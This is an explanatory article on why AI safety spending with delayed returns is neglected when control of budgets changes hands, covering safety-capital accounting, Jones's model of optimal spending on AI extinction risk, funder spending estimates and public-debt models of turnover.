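# Short-termism in AI safety investment: why spending with delayed returns is neglected when control changes hands

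## Safety spending that pays off later, and who controls it

Short-termism in AI safety investment is the tendency of companies and governments to spend too little on safety work that costs money now but lowers risk only years later. Economists know this problem from public debt and climate policy, where whoever pays for a long project may no longer be in charge when its benefits arrive. AI safety work can take several years to lower risk, and chief executives, boards and governments can all change in that time.

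A chief executive with money for one new safety project could hire researchers to work out how to control AI systems more capable than their developers, but she would expect nothing usable for about four years. Or she could buy better filters and a round of tests before the next product release, and show the board results this year. A minister with a research budget faces much the same choice, but answers to voters at an election instead of to a board.

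In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with four years to solve the core technical problems of steering AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the effort 20% of the compute (computing power) it had secured by then. Ten months later, a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received this compute. Their account does not settle why.

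### When the spending pays

Filters that block dangerous requests and tests before a release start to protect people within weeks, mostly against the faults of one model. Security upgrades, such as protecting a model's files better against theft, take months. Alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend) takes years, as do evaluation science (how to measure what a system can do, and how good those measurements are), training specialist staff and building public institutions. These timescales are rough, because research can produce results early and security projects can take longer than expected.

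How much of the necessary safety work pays off slowly is an open question. If filters and tests were enough, it would hardly matter who controlled the budget in five years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that many experts doubt whether incremental refinements of present techniques will suffice as systems grow more capable, but it leaves the right mix of refinement and primary research unclear.

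Slow work also depends on repeated funding decisions. The British government's AI Security Institute opened a grant fund for alignment research on 30 July 2025. According to the institute's *How to apply*, applicants would hear the outcome in November, and successful ones would then receive their money monthly in arrears as they reported milestones. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. In March 2026 the institute's *Our priority research areas* still listed summer 2026 as the expected date for new applications. By August the institute thought a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to run other academic grants.

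Developers sometimes invest in safety by delaying their work. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for its products was growing.

### Safety capital

The slow kinds of spending leave something behind. Safety capital, written S, is the accumulated knowledge, tools, trained staff and institutions that lower AI risk in later years. A standard equation for any stock that people build up and that wears out describes how it changes:

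S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + x(t)

Here x(t) is what the decision-maker spends in period t, and d is the share of the stock that becomes obsolete in each period. Suppose a laboratory starts with no safety capital, spends 10 a year and loses a fifth of its stock each year, so d = 0.2. Its safety capital is 10 after one year, 18 after two, 24.4 after three and 29.5 after four. If it kept spending 10 a year, the stock would level off at x/d = 50, where each year's spending only replaces what has become obsolete. If a new chief executive ends the programme after the fourth year, the stock falls to 23.6 after one year without spending and to 12.1 after four.

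Money spent in period t enters the stock in period t + 1, so what an incumbent spends in their last period adds to the stock only after someone else has taken control. The value of d for AI is uncertain and surely differs from item to item. An experienced researcher can carry her skills from one generation of models to the next, but a test that targets one model's weaknesses may be useless within a year. The loss of trained staff to work outside safety also counts towards d.

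The nearest equivalent in the AI literature has no d, so safety knowledge never goes out of date. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats this knowledge as a stock that reduces the danger of catastrophe at every later level of capability. In the paper's scenario, a laboratory puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research, and one year of learning at that rate multiplies all later danger by about 0.36. (Half of the learning would happen without any dedicated compute.) If a fifth of this knowledge went out of date each year, which Gan does not assume, the multiplier would rise back to about 0.52 after two years without new research. Gan presents the scenario's inputs as illustrations, not estimates.

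*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that when safety research draws its extra compute from customer services, more of the research should come early, because early knowledge protects more of the remaining period. In the paper's scenario, this kind of spending cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. But the paper assumes that a single regulator of a single laboratory decides the spending and stays in charge from start to finish.

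### Incumbents and successors

In practice, whoever controls a budget has to consider who will control it next. The incumbent is whoever controls the budget now, which may be a government, party, chief executive or board. Turnover means that control passes from one incumbent to another, and persistence is the chance that the incumbent keeps control in the next period.

An election can hand a new government the whole public stock of safety capital, including institutions and staff. A coup can do the same, but its timing is not known in advance. In a company, the board can replace the chief executive, shareholders can replace the board, and a buyer can replace the owners. The incumbent is not always obvious. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes a trust of financially disinterested trustees who can elect a majority of the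 board. It also describes a single share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. If he is right, a founder who pays for long-term safety research today has some idea of who will inherit it, and some reason to worry about the trust's commitment to safety.

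A leading laboratory can also lose its lead to a rival. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language model performance, has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the longest lead, GPT-4's, at roughly a year and the next longest at a little over three months. These figures include cases where a company overtook its own best model, so the lead among laboratories changes less often. Unusually for a change of control, the overtaken laboratory keeps its budget and staff but loses influence over the most capable systems. Its safety capital does not pass to the new leader unless the laboratory publishes what it knows or its people move.

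The out-of-office weight, λ, measures how much an incumbent values benefits that arrive after she has lost control, separately from how likely she is to lose it. It is 0 if she places no value on them and 1 if she values them fully. Discounting means giving later benefits less weight than present ones. The discount factor, δ, is the weight that a decision-maker sure of staying in control gives to a benefit one period later. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 100 next year is worth 90 today. Present bias, β, is an extra discount applied equally to benefits in all later periods. Polarization is how much successive incumbents differ in the value they place on the same public good, though the measure varies between papers.

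"Too little" spending needs a benchmark. Economists use the planner, an imaginary decision-maker who keeps control for ever and counts everyone's costs and benefits.

The planner can also rely on herself to carry out her plans. Other people run into time inconsistency, where a plan is best when someone makes it but no longer best for whoever later decides whether to follow it. Harstad (2020) points out in *Technology and Time Inconsistency* that fear of losing power is enough to give policymakers time-inconsistent preferences. One remedy is commitment, an arrangement that makes later decision-makers carry out a choice made now or leaves them worse off if they depart from it.

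Where no such arrangement exists, theorists often look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each incumbent does the best she can given how the others will behave, and responds only to present conditions. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) informally describes these strategies as depending only on past events that still affect payoffs. In AI safety, a new leader would consider the stock of safety capital, the money available and the state of the technology, but not who kept which promise. This assumption rules out reciprocity, in which two parties each protect the other's research programme because the other did so last time. Where reciprocity exists, models that leave it out may underestimate spending.

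### Three causes that can produce the same budget

People confuse three reasons for low safety spending: impatience, harm that falls on outsiders, and expected loss of control. An invented example distinguishes them. Four safety projects each cost 10 in this term of office and prevent some harm in the next. The planner, who has δ = 0.9, funds a project if 0.9 times the harm it prevents is more than 10.

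| Project | Harm prevented next term | Value today to the planner | Value today at half the planner's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| B | 25 | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| C | 18 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| D | 12 | 10.8 | 5.4 |

The planner funds all four and spends 40. An impatient incumbent with δ = 0.45 funds only A and B and spends 20, even though she is sure to stay in office and would bear all the harm herself. A second incumbent is as patient as the planner and sure to stay in office, but half of the harm would fall on people whose losses don't affect her. Her weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so she also spends 20. A third is equally patient and would bear all the harm while in office, but she has an even chance of losing office and doesn't care what happens after that (λ = 0). Her weight is also 0.45, so she spends 20 as well.

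These incumbents have identical budgets but respond to different remedies. Guaranteed tenure returns the third incumbent's spending to 40 and leaves the other two's unchanged. Full liability for damage returns only the second incumbent's spending to 40. If the third incumbent had valued later benefits fully (λ = 1), the risk of losing office would not have reduced her spending.

The causes can also combine. An incumbent who bears half the harm and has an even chance of staying gives next term's benefits a weight of 0.225. Project A is then worth 9 to her, less than it costs, and she funds nothing. In his work on climate technology, Harstad finds that time inconsistency can justify investment subsidies about as large as those justified by externalities (effects on outsiders that the decision-maker does not pay for). He also finds that the two together have a larger effect than the sum of their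 separate effects.

Writing on AI often fails to separate these causes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses one heading, collective action problems, for both elections that interrupt safety policy and actors who free-ride on each other's safety investment. Its example of interruption is a 2023 American order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government, an oversight that ended when the government changed. This kind of interruption comes from turnover and would be a problem even in a country with no rivals, whereas free-riding comes from outsiders and would persist even if the government never changed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also points to outsiders, attributing a probable undersupply of exploratory safety research to high upfront costs and to spillovers, meaning benefits that reach people who did not pay. OpenAI's plan fits this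 description, since the company intended to share its results and help make other developers' models safe. Economists call it a common-pool problem when rivals and successors all draw on one shared stock and each bears only part of the loss from depleting it.

Commercial rivalry can also make patient managers act as if they were impatient. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, each one speeds up until saving another month would add 0.083 to the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger. Discounting and the harm to other laboratories could together justify only 0.0075 of this, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership. He gets that share by subtraction, because he fixes the racing speed in advance and fits the strength of the contest to match. Still, the model shows how rivalry could have this effect. It can't be used to predict how expected turnover affects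 a safety budget, because no manager loses office in it and safety effort is fixed.

### Where the models come from

There appears to be no published model of AI safety spending under successive leaders. Gan's two papers model a stock of safety knowledge but no change of leadership. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines how much safety training a model provider and the firms that build on its model each pay for, but does not cover succession. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) does cover successors, but they inherit a set of compliance procedures. It argues that a new government may learn to satisfy inherited checks while shifting authority in ways their designers never wanted, which suggests that some of what one leader builds for safety may serve a successor's ends.

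Most formal work on how governments spend when a successor may take over comes from research on public debt, climate policy and public goods. In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy*, Alesina and Tabellini (1987) study governments that alternate in office and disagree about how to divide spending between two public goods. These governments borrow more than a planner would, and they borrow more when they disagree more or when the current government is more likely to lose office. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) study two parties that alternate at random and invest in technology that makes a public good cheaper to provide later. In their model, higher turnover raises the stock of technology when polarization is low, so expecting to lose office does not always reduce investment.

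These results apply to AI only by analogy. Neglecting safety capital is like public borrowing in that the incumbent has more to spend now and the successor starts out worse off. But a new generation of AI models can make safety capital worthless, whereas public debt remains until a government repays it, defaults on it or lets inflation erode it. The climate models often deal with equipment that keeps working after a change of government, such as a wind farm. A research team stops work when a new chief executive withdraws its compute, and only what it has already learned and passed on survives.

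## How much a permanent decision-maker would spend, and how long the return takes

Whether AI safety is underfunded depends on what someone who never lost control would spend on it. The best-known estimate comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* In his model, a single decision-maker represents the whole American population. Nobody ever replaces her, but unlike the planner, she places no value on future generations.

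### Jones's model

The decision-maker has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest. After a period of T years comes a single chance of human extinction, p(x), which is lower the more she has spent. If humanity survives, people enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V. She chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x))δV

where u is the satisfaction people get from consumption and δ is the discount factor for the whole period. (Some of the letters differ from Jones's own.) The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

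u′(y − x) = −p′(x)δV

The left side is the value of consuming one more dollar today. The right side is the amount by which spending that dollar on safety instead would lower the chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of the lives at stake. If the left side is larger even when x is zero, she should spend nothing on safety.

To get numbers, Jones assumes that money can remove only part of the risk, and that each additional dollar removes less than the one before. He then picks a baseline value and a range around that value for each uncertain quantity.

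| Quantity | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk which a whole year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

The value of 180 comes from dividing the $10 million that American agencies commonly place on preventing one death by consumption of about $56,000 per person. A benefit one year later gets a weight of 0.99.

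In the baseline case, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. The best share is 16.9% if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away, because investing for more years can make up for spending less each year.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending was ineffective. When he added one future generation as large as the present population, the average rose to 18.4%.

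### A problem with the units

These shares look too high by the paper's own definitions. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years totals 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The mismatch seems to arise because the equation includes ten years of spending in the effect on risk, but only one year of lost consumption in the cost.

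When the cost of spending is counted for all ten years, the best level of spending at Jones's baseline falls to zero. The initial risk has to exceed about 2.4% for any spending to be worthwhile. At a risk of 5%, the best level is 8.3% of GDP a year, and at a risk of 1% with one future generation included, it is 2.7%. These figures are recalculated from the paper's equation and are not results that Jones reports.

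So Jones's claim that spending 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios, which he repeated in a Stanford business school interview (Gilson, 2026), holds only if the risk is higher than his baseline or people have some concern for future generations. Many AI researchers think the risk is higher. In the survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 of them, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At that level of risk, a population that cared only about itself should still spend heavily, provided the spending reduces the risk effectively.

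### Does the money reduce the risk?

Nobody has measured how much risk would be eliminated by spending a year's GDP on AI safety, yet this matters more than almost anything else in the model. Even with a 5% risk and the corrected cost, the best amount to spend is zero if a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 28% of the removable risk.

The model also assumes that spending may have no effect but never does harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about the paper (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), disputes this. The commenter points out that people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of making it worse, and that a government that suddenly spent $100 billion a year might leave the world in more danger than if it had spent nothing. Safety research that makes AI systems more useful could have this effect by speeding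 up their development. This is a reason to spend carefully and expand gradually, but it justifies spending nothing only if funders can't tell good projects from bad ones.

Danial Lashkari argues in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that the costs of protection were well defined during the Covid-19 pandemic, which Jones uses as a comparison. It is less clear what spending on AI safety would buy, and most proposed measures also affect how fast companies develop the technology. Part of the true cost may therefore be slower progress, which safety budgets don't include. Lashkari also doubts the surveys behind the risk estimates, because the way questions are framed and people's trouble with small probabilities can distort the answers.

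In her discussion in *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly but questions valuing a life at $10 million. That figure comes from dangers such as car accidents, where a country that pays for safety gets most of the benefit. Applying it to extinction assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. By her rough calculation, the American programme to detect and deflect asteroids cost at most $3 billion and lowered the chance of losing the country's population over ten years by about 12 in a million. With 340 million people at risk, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses after allowing for the ten-year wait.

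This comparison shows what governments have been willing to pay, which may differ from what they should pay. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not defend against asteroids, so public opposition alone can't explain the low spending. She suggests the public struggles to judge small probabilities, and that countries may prefer to let others pay. Both problems are probably worse for AI, where the probability itself is in dispute.

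Another commenter on the forum post objects that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. A donor who values all lives equally therefore has good reason to compare AI safety with malaria prevention. But that figure doesn't determine how much a government should pay to protect its own citizens. Governments usually keep funding road safety even though bed nets save lives for less money.

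### What funders spend

No estimate covers all AI safety spending. Philanthropy is the easiest part to count, because many foundations publish their grants. The software engineer Stephen McAleese used grant databases to estimate worldwide spending on existential risk from AI in 2024, according to *Future-proofing*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field, gives its own totals in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund, a platform that also makes grants, has the widest list of funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

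| Estimate | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, in DT Next | Grants against existential risk, worldwide | Just over $100m | – | – |
| Coefficient Giving | Its own commitments to technical safety, security and building the field | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn (on track) |
| Manifund | AI safety giving by 13 funders | – | About $570m | About $1.85bn (expected) |

The totals in the last row are the sums of the bulletin's entries. They include some money twice because funders also give to each other.

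The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 alone were larger than McAleese's worldwide total. Coefficient's figure includes security and training programmes, which a narrow count of existential-risk research might leave out. Databases also miss some grants. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database omitted a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

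The 2026 total is also partly a forecast. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had still not published a list of its AI safety grants when the latest bulletin appeared. To estimate the figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) took a running total on Longview's website and doubled its increase over the first half of the year. That method gives about $354 million, whereas the later edition forecasts $200 million.

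Company spending is much harder to find. Olson (2026) suggests in the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, but a headcount leaves out computing power, which can be a large part of the cost. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* counts publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which measures output instead of spending and misses research they don't publish. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, none of which is a budget. Its highest grade for existential safety is a D+, but a low grade could reflect badly spent money as easily as too little money.

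Government figures, by contrast, are too broad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American public contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, but this covers all AI, and there is no official total for safety. Chevalier reports that Congress and the president cut spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets while maintaining asteroid defence. Joint funds also make it hard to add up each funder's spending. The British Alignment Project's £27 million includes contributions from charities and from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and Manifund could find no breakdown by funder.

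One percent of American GDP is about $310 billion a year, roughly 170 times what philanthropists are expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. How much companies and governments spend is unknown, but even if they spent ten times as much as philanthropists, the total would be around $20 billion.

### Indifference to posterity is not enough

In the selfish version of the model, all the benefit goes to people alive today and arrives within five to twenty years. A president aged 60 would expect to live through most of that period, and her voters and children through more of it. The common explanation for neglect of catastrophic risks, that the victims haven't been born yet, therefore doesn't apply here, at least for anyone who believes that the risk is around 5% and that money can reduce it.

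A leader who believed all this might still spend very little because she expects other countries or companies to pay, or because she cares less about the benefit once she is out of office. In another recalculation, with a 5% risk and the corrected cost, giving the benefit half its weight cuts the best spending from 8.3% of GDP a year to about 0.6%. The drop is this large because, at full weight, the first dollar of safety spending is worth only about twice its cost.

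Extinction is an unusual case because it would kill a former president along with everyone else. Even an entirely selfish president should therefore give some weight to extinction that happens after she leaves office. But a smaller disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, might not harm her, and her successor might get the blame. Most of her political gain from safety spending, such as credit for avoiding a danger, also depends on her being in office when the benefit becomes visible.

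### Timelines and terms of office

Whether the payoff arrives during a leader's tenure depends on when the danger arrives. Forecasts are an imperfect guide to this because they usually give dates for a level of capability, not for a catastrophe. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that many experts now think transformative AI (AI that would change society profoundly) may arrive within the next few years. The head of its AI safety grantmaking also expected it sooner than before, but remained uncertain and thought most of the work would be worthwhile even if the technology took much longer. In the 2023 survey that Jones cites for the size of the risk, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They answered before much of the recent progress, but some forecasters still expect such machines only around the middle of the century.

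Terms of office are short compared with this spread. An American president serves a four-year term and can win election only twice. A French president serves a five-year term. A British parliament lasts at most five years, but prime ministers can leave office sooner. Britain changed its prime minister five times between July 2016 and July 2024, and only one of those changes followed a general election. China, by contrast, removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018.

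Chief executives have no fixed term. At large American companies they typically last between five and ten years, depending on whether one counts those still in the job or those who have left. Founders often stay longer. Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since 2004. Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019, and Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since 2021.

In an invented example, a leader has four years left in office. A catastrophe is certain to come within five years under short timelines and within 25 under long timelines, and it is equally likely in each year of that period. A project helps only if it finishes before the year the catastrophe would come.

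| Time the project takes | Short timelines: chance it helps | Short timelines: chance it helps during her term | Long timelines: chance it helps | Long timelines: chance it helps during her term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 60% | 96% | 12% |
| 2 years | 60% | 40% | 92% | 8% |
| 4 years | 20% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

For a one-year project, such as better security, short timelines raise the chance of a payoff during her term from 12% to 60%. If she believes in short timelines and still neglects such a project, expecting to lose office is a weak excuse. A four-year research programme, like the one OpenAI announced in 2023, never pays off during her term. Short timelines make it even less attractive, because the danger will probably arrive before the results.

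So short timelines weaken the case that turnover explains the neglect of quick safety work, but they don't weaken it for slow work. If a leader has only one year left in her term, however, even the one-year project would finish too late to protect anyone while she is in charge.

### The case for waiting

Low spending today might also be efficient. Researchers in five years will know more about the systems they have to make safe, and AI tools may let them work faster. Money invested until then earns interest, and work on today's AI systems may be obsolete by the time the danger comes. Lashkari similarly notes that the model has only one decision, whereas in reality people learn about the danger as they use the technology.

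A simple rule, derived here for illustration, shows when this argument succeeds. Compare a dollar spent today with the same dollar invested and spent on the same work a year later. Let r be the interest rate, g the growth in what a dollar of research buys, and d the share of safety capital that becomes obsolete each year. Let h be the chance that the danger comes in the year between the two finishing dates, if it has not come already. Waiting is better if

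(1 − h)(1 + r)(1 + g) > h + (1 − h)(1 − d)

The left side covers the later dollar, which buys more but helps only if the danger does not arrive that year. The right side covers the earlier dollar, which also helps if the danger arrives that year and otherwise loses some of its value to obsolescence. The rule assumes that each unit of safety capital is equally useful whenever the danger arrives.

Suppose interest is 5%. If tests of one generation of models lose half their value each year, and a dollar buys 10% more testing next year, waiting is better unless h is above about 40%. If training researchers loses only 5% of its value each year and gets no cheaper, waiting is better only if h is below about 9%. Under the long timelines in the table, h is around 4% in the early years, so waiting is better even for training. Under the short timelines, h soon passes 20%, so a patient planner would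 train researchers now and leave many of the tests until later.

The case for waiting is weakest where it assumes that a dollar spent later buys at least as much as a dollar spent now. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to expand, hire and plan. This is a funder's judgement about its own field, not a measurement. If a year's delay meant that a dollar bought 10% less training, spending now would be better even with no chance of danger in the coming year. Coefficient also says that a shortage of its own staff is the main thing preventing it from having more impact, which suggests that there are limits to how fast anyone can spend well.

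Safety researchers can wait for the extra knowledge if it comes from using more advanced AI. But if it comes from earlier safety research, nobody gains it unless somebody funds that research first.

The recent rise in philanthropic spending does little to settle which account is right, because funders would spend more whether they had waited efficiently until the danger was closer or had neglected the problem and then changed their minds. What happens to the unspent money is better evidence. A planner who delays for good reasons keeps the money for safety work, because she will be the one who spends it. The argument for waiting relies on that investment, so it doesn't apply to an incumbent who uses the money for something else and leaves the work to her successor.

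## How the chance of losing control lowers the value of later benefits

The risk of losing control lowers the value of a later benefit by an amount that depends on the size of the risk and on how much the incumbent values benefits that arrive while out of office. Economists who study public debt have modelled both factors, and their results can be summarized in one short formula.

### The weight on a later benefit

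Suppose a project prevents harm k years from now, and let p(k) be the chance that the incumbent is in control that year. If she is, she values the benefit fully. If she isn't, she values it at the out-of-office weight, λ. On average she values it at

p(k) + λ[1 − p(k)] = λ + (1 − λ)p(k)

Like the planner, she also discounts by δ for each year of waiting. The weight she gives the benefit today is therefore

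w(k) = δ^k[λ + (1 − λ)p(k)]

If she is certain to be in control, or if λ = 1, the bracket equals 1 and her weight is the same as the planner's, δ^k.

The formula is a rearranged version of one in *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation* (Aguiar and Amador, 2011), a study of debt and investment in developing countries. In that model, political parties benefit more from public spending while they are in power. A governing party can choose the kind of public good it likes, or steer a large share of the money to itself. Holding office may also change how people weigh present benefits against later ones.

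The table shows what a benefit of 100 is worth today when δ = 0.9. Persistence (π) is 80% where it appears. These values, including λ = 0.2, are illustrative, not estimates for any real leader.

| Who decides | Benefit in 1 year | In 2 years | In 4 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 90 | 81 | 65.6 | 34.9 |
| Two groups with even odds, λ = 0.2 | 54 | 48.6 | 39.4 | 20.9 |
| Two groups with persistent power, λ = 0.2 | 75.6 | 60.3 | 42.8 | 21.0 |
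| Leader who leaves for good, λ = 0.2 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 34.6 | 10.0 |
| Leader who leaves for good, λ = 0 | 72 | 51.8 | 26.9 | 3.7 |

### Two groups with even odds

Take two parties that are equally likely to govern in every later year, whoever governs now. Then p(k) is always 1/2, and the weight becomes

w(k) = δ^k(1 + λ)/2

The last factor is the same for every later year, which makes this exactly present bias, with β = (1 + λ)/2. If λ = 0.2, then β = 0.6. The benefit loses 46% of its value if it arrives next year instead of now, but each further year of delay reduces the remaining value by only 10%, as it does for the planner. With two parties, β can't fall below 0.5, even if neither cares what happens when it is out of power. With three equally likely parties and λ = 0.2, β is about 0.47.

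Present bias leads governments to reject projects that were planned earlier. Suppose the government could fund a safety project next year that costs 10 and prevents harm worth 15 the year after. Today's incumbent discounts the cost as well as the benefit, because spending on safety leaves next year's government less money for its own priorities. The cost is worth 5.4 today and the benefit 7.3, so the incumbent wants the project. Next year, the cost counts in full at 10 and the benefit is worth 8.1, so whoever is in office turns the project down, though the planner would have funded it.

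Today's incumbent supports the project mainly because her opponents might be the ones who pay for it. If she is out of office next year, the money would otherwise go to their priorities, which she values at only 2. The project's benefit would still be worth 8.1 to her, because she might be back in power to enjoy it. If she is in office, she would have to give up spending she values at 10, so she refuses. An opposition party can therefore sincerely demand more long-term investment and drop the demand once it wins. If every government reasons this way, each can leave the project to the next, and none starts it.

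### When power tends to persist

Governments usually have a better than even chance of still being in power a year later. If two groups compete and the current one keeps control with probability π each year, its chance of governing k years from now is

p(k) = 1/2 + (1/2)(2π − 1)^k

The current holder's chance of being in control starts at 100%. Each year, the gap between that chance and 50% changes by a factor of 2π − 1, where π is the probability that control stays in the same hands from one year to the next. If π is 80%, the current holder's chance of being in control is 80% after one year, 68% after two, 61% after three and just over 50% after ten.

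For a fairly secure party, the loss of value spreads over several years. The benefit loses about 24% of its value with the first year of delay, 20% with the second and 17% with the third, and the yearly loss gradually approaches the planner's 10%. This party therefore values next year's benefit much more than a party with even odds does (75.6 against 54), but the two value a benefit ten years away almost equally, because ten years is long enough for either to have lost power and won it back.

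If persistence is zero, control changes hands every period. When each period is one term, a benefit of 100 is worth 18 to the incumbent if it arrives next term and 81 if it arrives the term after that.

### A leader who leaves for good

Chief executives seldom return after losing their jobs. (Sam Altman, who came back to OpenAI days after its board removed him in November 2023, was an exception.) A president in her last permitted term can't return either. For a leader who keeps control with probability π each year and never gets it back, p(k) = π^k. If she also doesn't care what happens after she leaves, so that λ = 0, the weight is

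w(k) = (δπ)^k

A decision-maker with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and an 80% chance of keeping control each year behaves exactly like someone who is certain to stay but has a discount factor of 0.72. This impatience compounds over time, so a benefit of 100 in ten years is worth less than 4 to her now.

But she doesn't go back on her plans. Today, the project that costs 10 next year and prevents harm worth 15 the year after has a cost worth 7.2 to her and a benefit worth 7.8. Next year, if she is still in charge, they will be worth 10 and 10.8, so she approves the project both times. She cares only about futures in which she is still in charge, and in each of them she faces the same choice as today. She would gain nothing from binding her successors, because what they do doesn't matter to her.

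A leader who might return, or who cares about what happens after she leaves, has a stake in the years when someone else is in charge. She would like that person to invest for the long term, but that person will also favour benefits that arrive during their own time in office. One example in the table is a leader who never returns but has λ = 0.2. For spending ten years from now, she favours any project that prevents at least 11.8 of harm the following year for each 10 it costs. Whoever is in charge by then will require at least 13.2.

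Placing a low value on the future and tending to abandon plans are therefore separate problems. The party with even odds values a benefit in ten years more than five times as highly as the leader who leaves for good and doesn't care what happens afterwards, yet the party's plans are the ones that get abandoned. In companies, when a hired manager leaves with nothing at stake, the low value placed on the future is probably the greater worry. A founder who keeps her shares still cares about the company after she leaves, and has more reason to limit what her successors can do.

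### What the leaders disagree about

The formula takes λ as given, but the older debt models explain where it comes from. In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990), a government values later benefits less because the next government will spend the money on something else. *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* (Pettersson Lidbom, 2000) gives the example of a government that wants a lot of defence and little welfare, and expects to lose to one with the opposite preference. It borrows for defence now because the repayments will come mostly out of its successor's welfare spending. Both sides have this incentive, so the model predicts too much debt whichever party is in power.

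Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, assume instead that the governments disagree about how much to spend. A conservative government that knows its successor will want more public spending can cut taxes and borrow, which leaves the successor with less to spend. This makes taxes too low now and too high later, which hurts taxpayers. If the conservatives care enough about holding spending down, they borrow more than they would if they were sure of staying in office. Pettersson Lidbom explains that a left-wing government that expects to lose has an incentive to pay off debt instead, so that its successor will spend more.

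Pettersson Lidbom tested the two predictions on 277 Swedish municipalities, using elections from 1976 to 1994. He estimates that right-wing governments certain of defeat raise debt by 15% compared with those certain of staying in power, while left-wing governments lower it by 11%. This fits Persson and Svensson's model but not Alesina and Tabellini's. Nobody can observe how likely a government thinks it is to lose, so he inferred this from election results and from how often power changed hands in each municipality. The estimates would be wrong if municipalities where power changed hands often also borrowed differently for other reasons, a problem he acknowledges. Four earlier studies, which used American data or compared rich countries, had found no systematic evidence that governments use debt in this way.

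In the formula, with λ between 0 and 1, a greater chance of losing office always lowers the value of saving for later, yet Swedish left-wing governments saved more when defeat was more likely. The formula leaves out the incumbent's power to influence what her successor does, which can make expected defeat a reason to invest.

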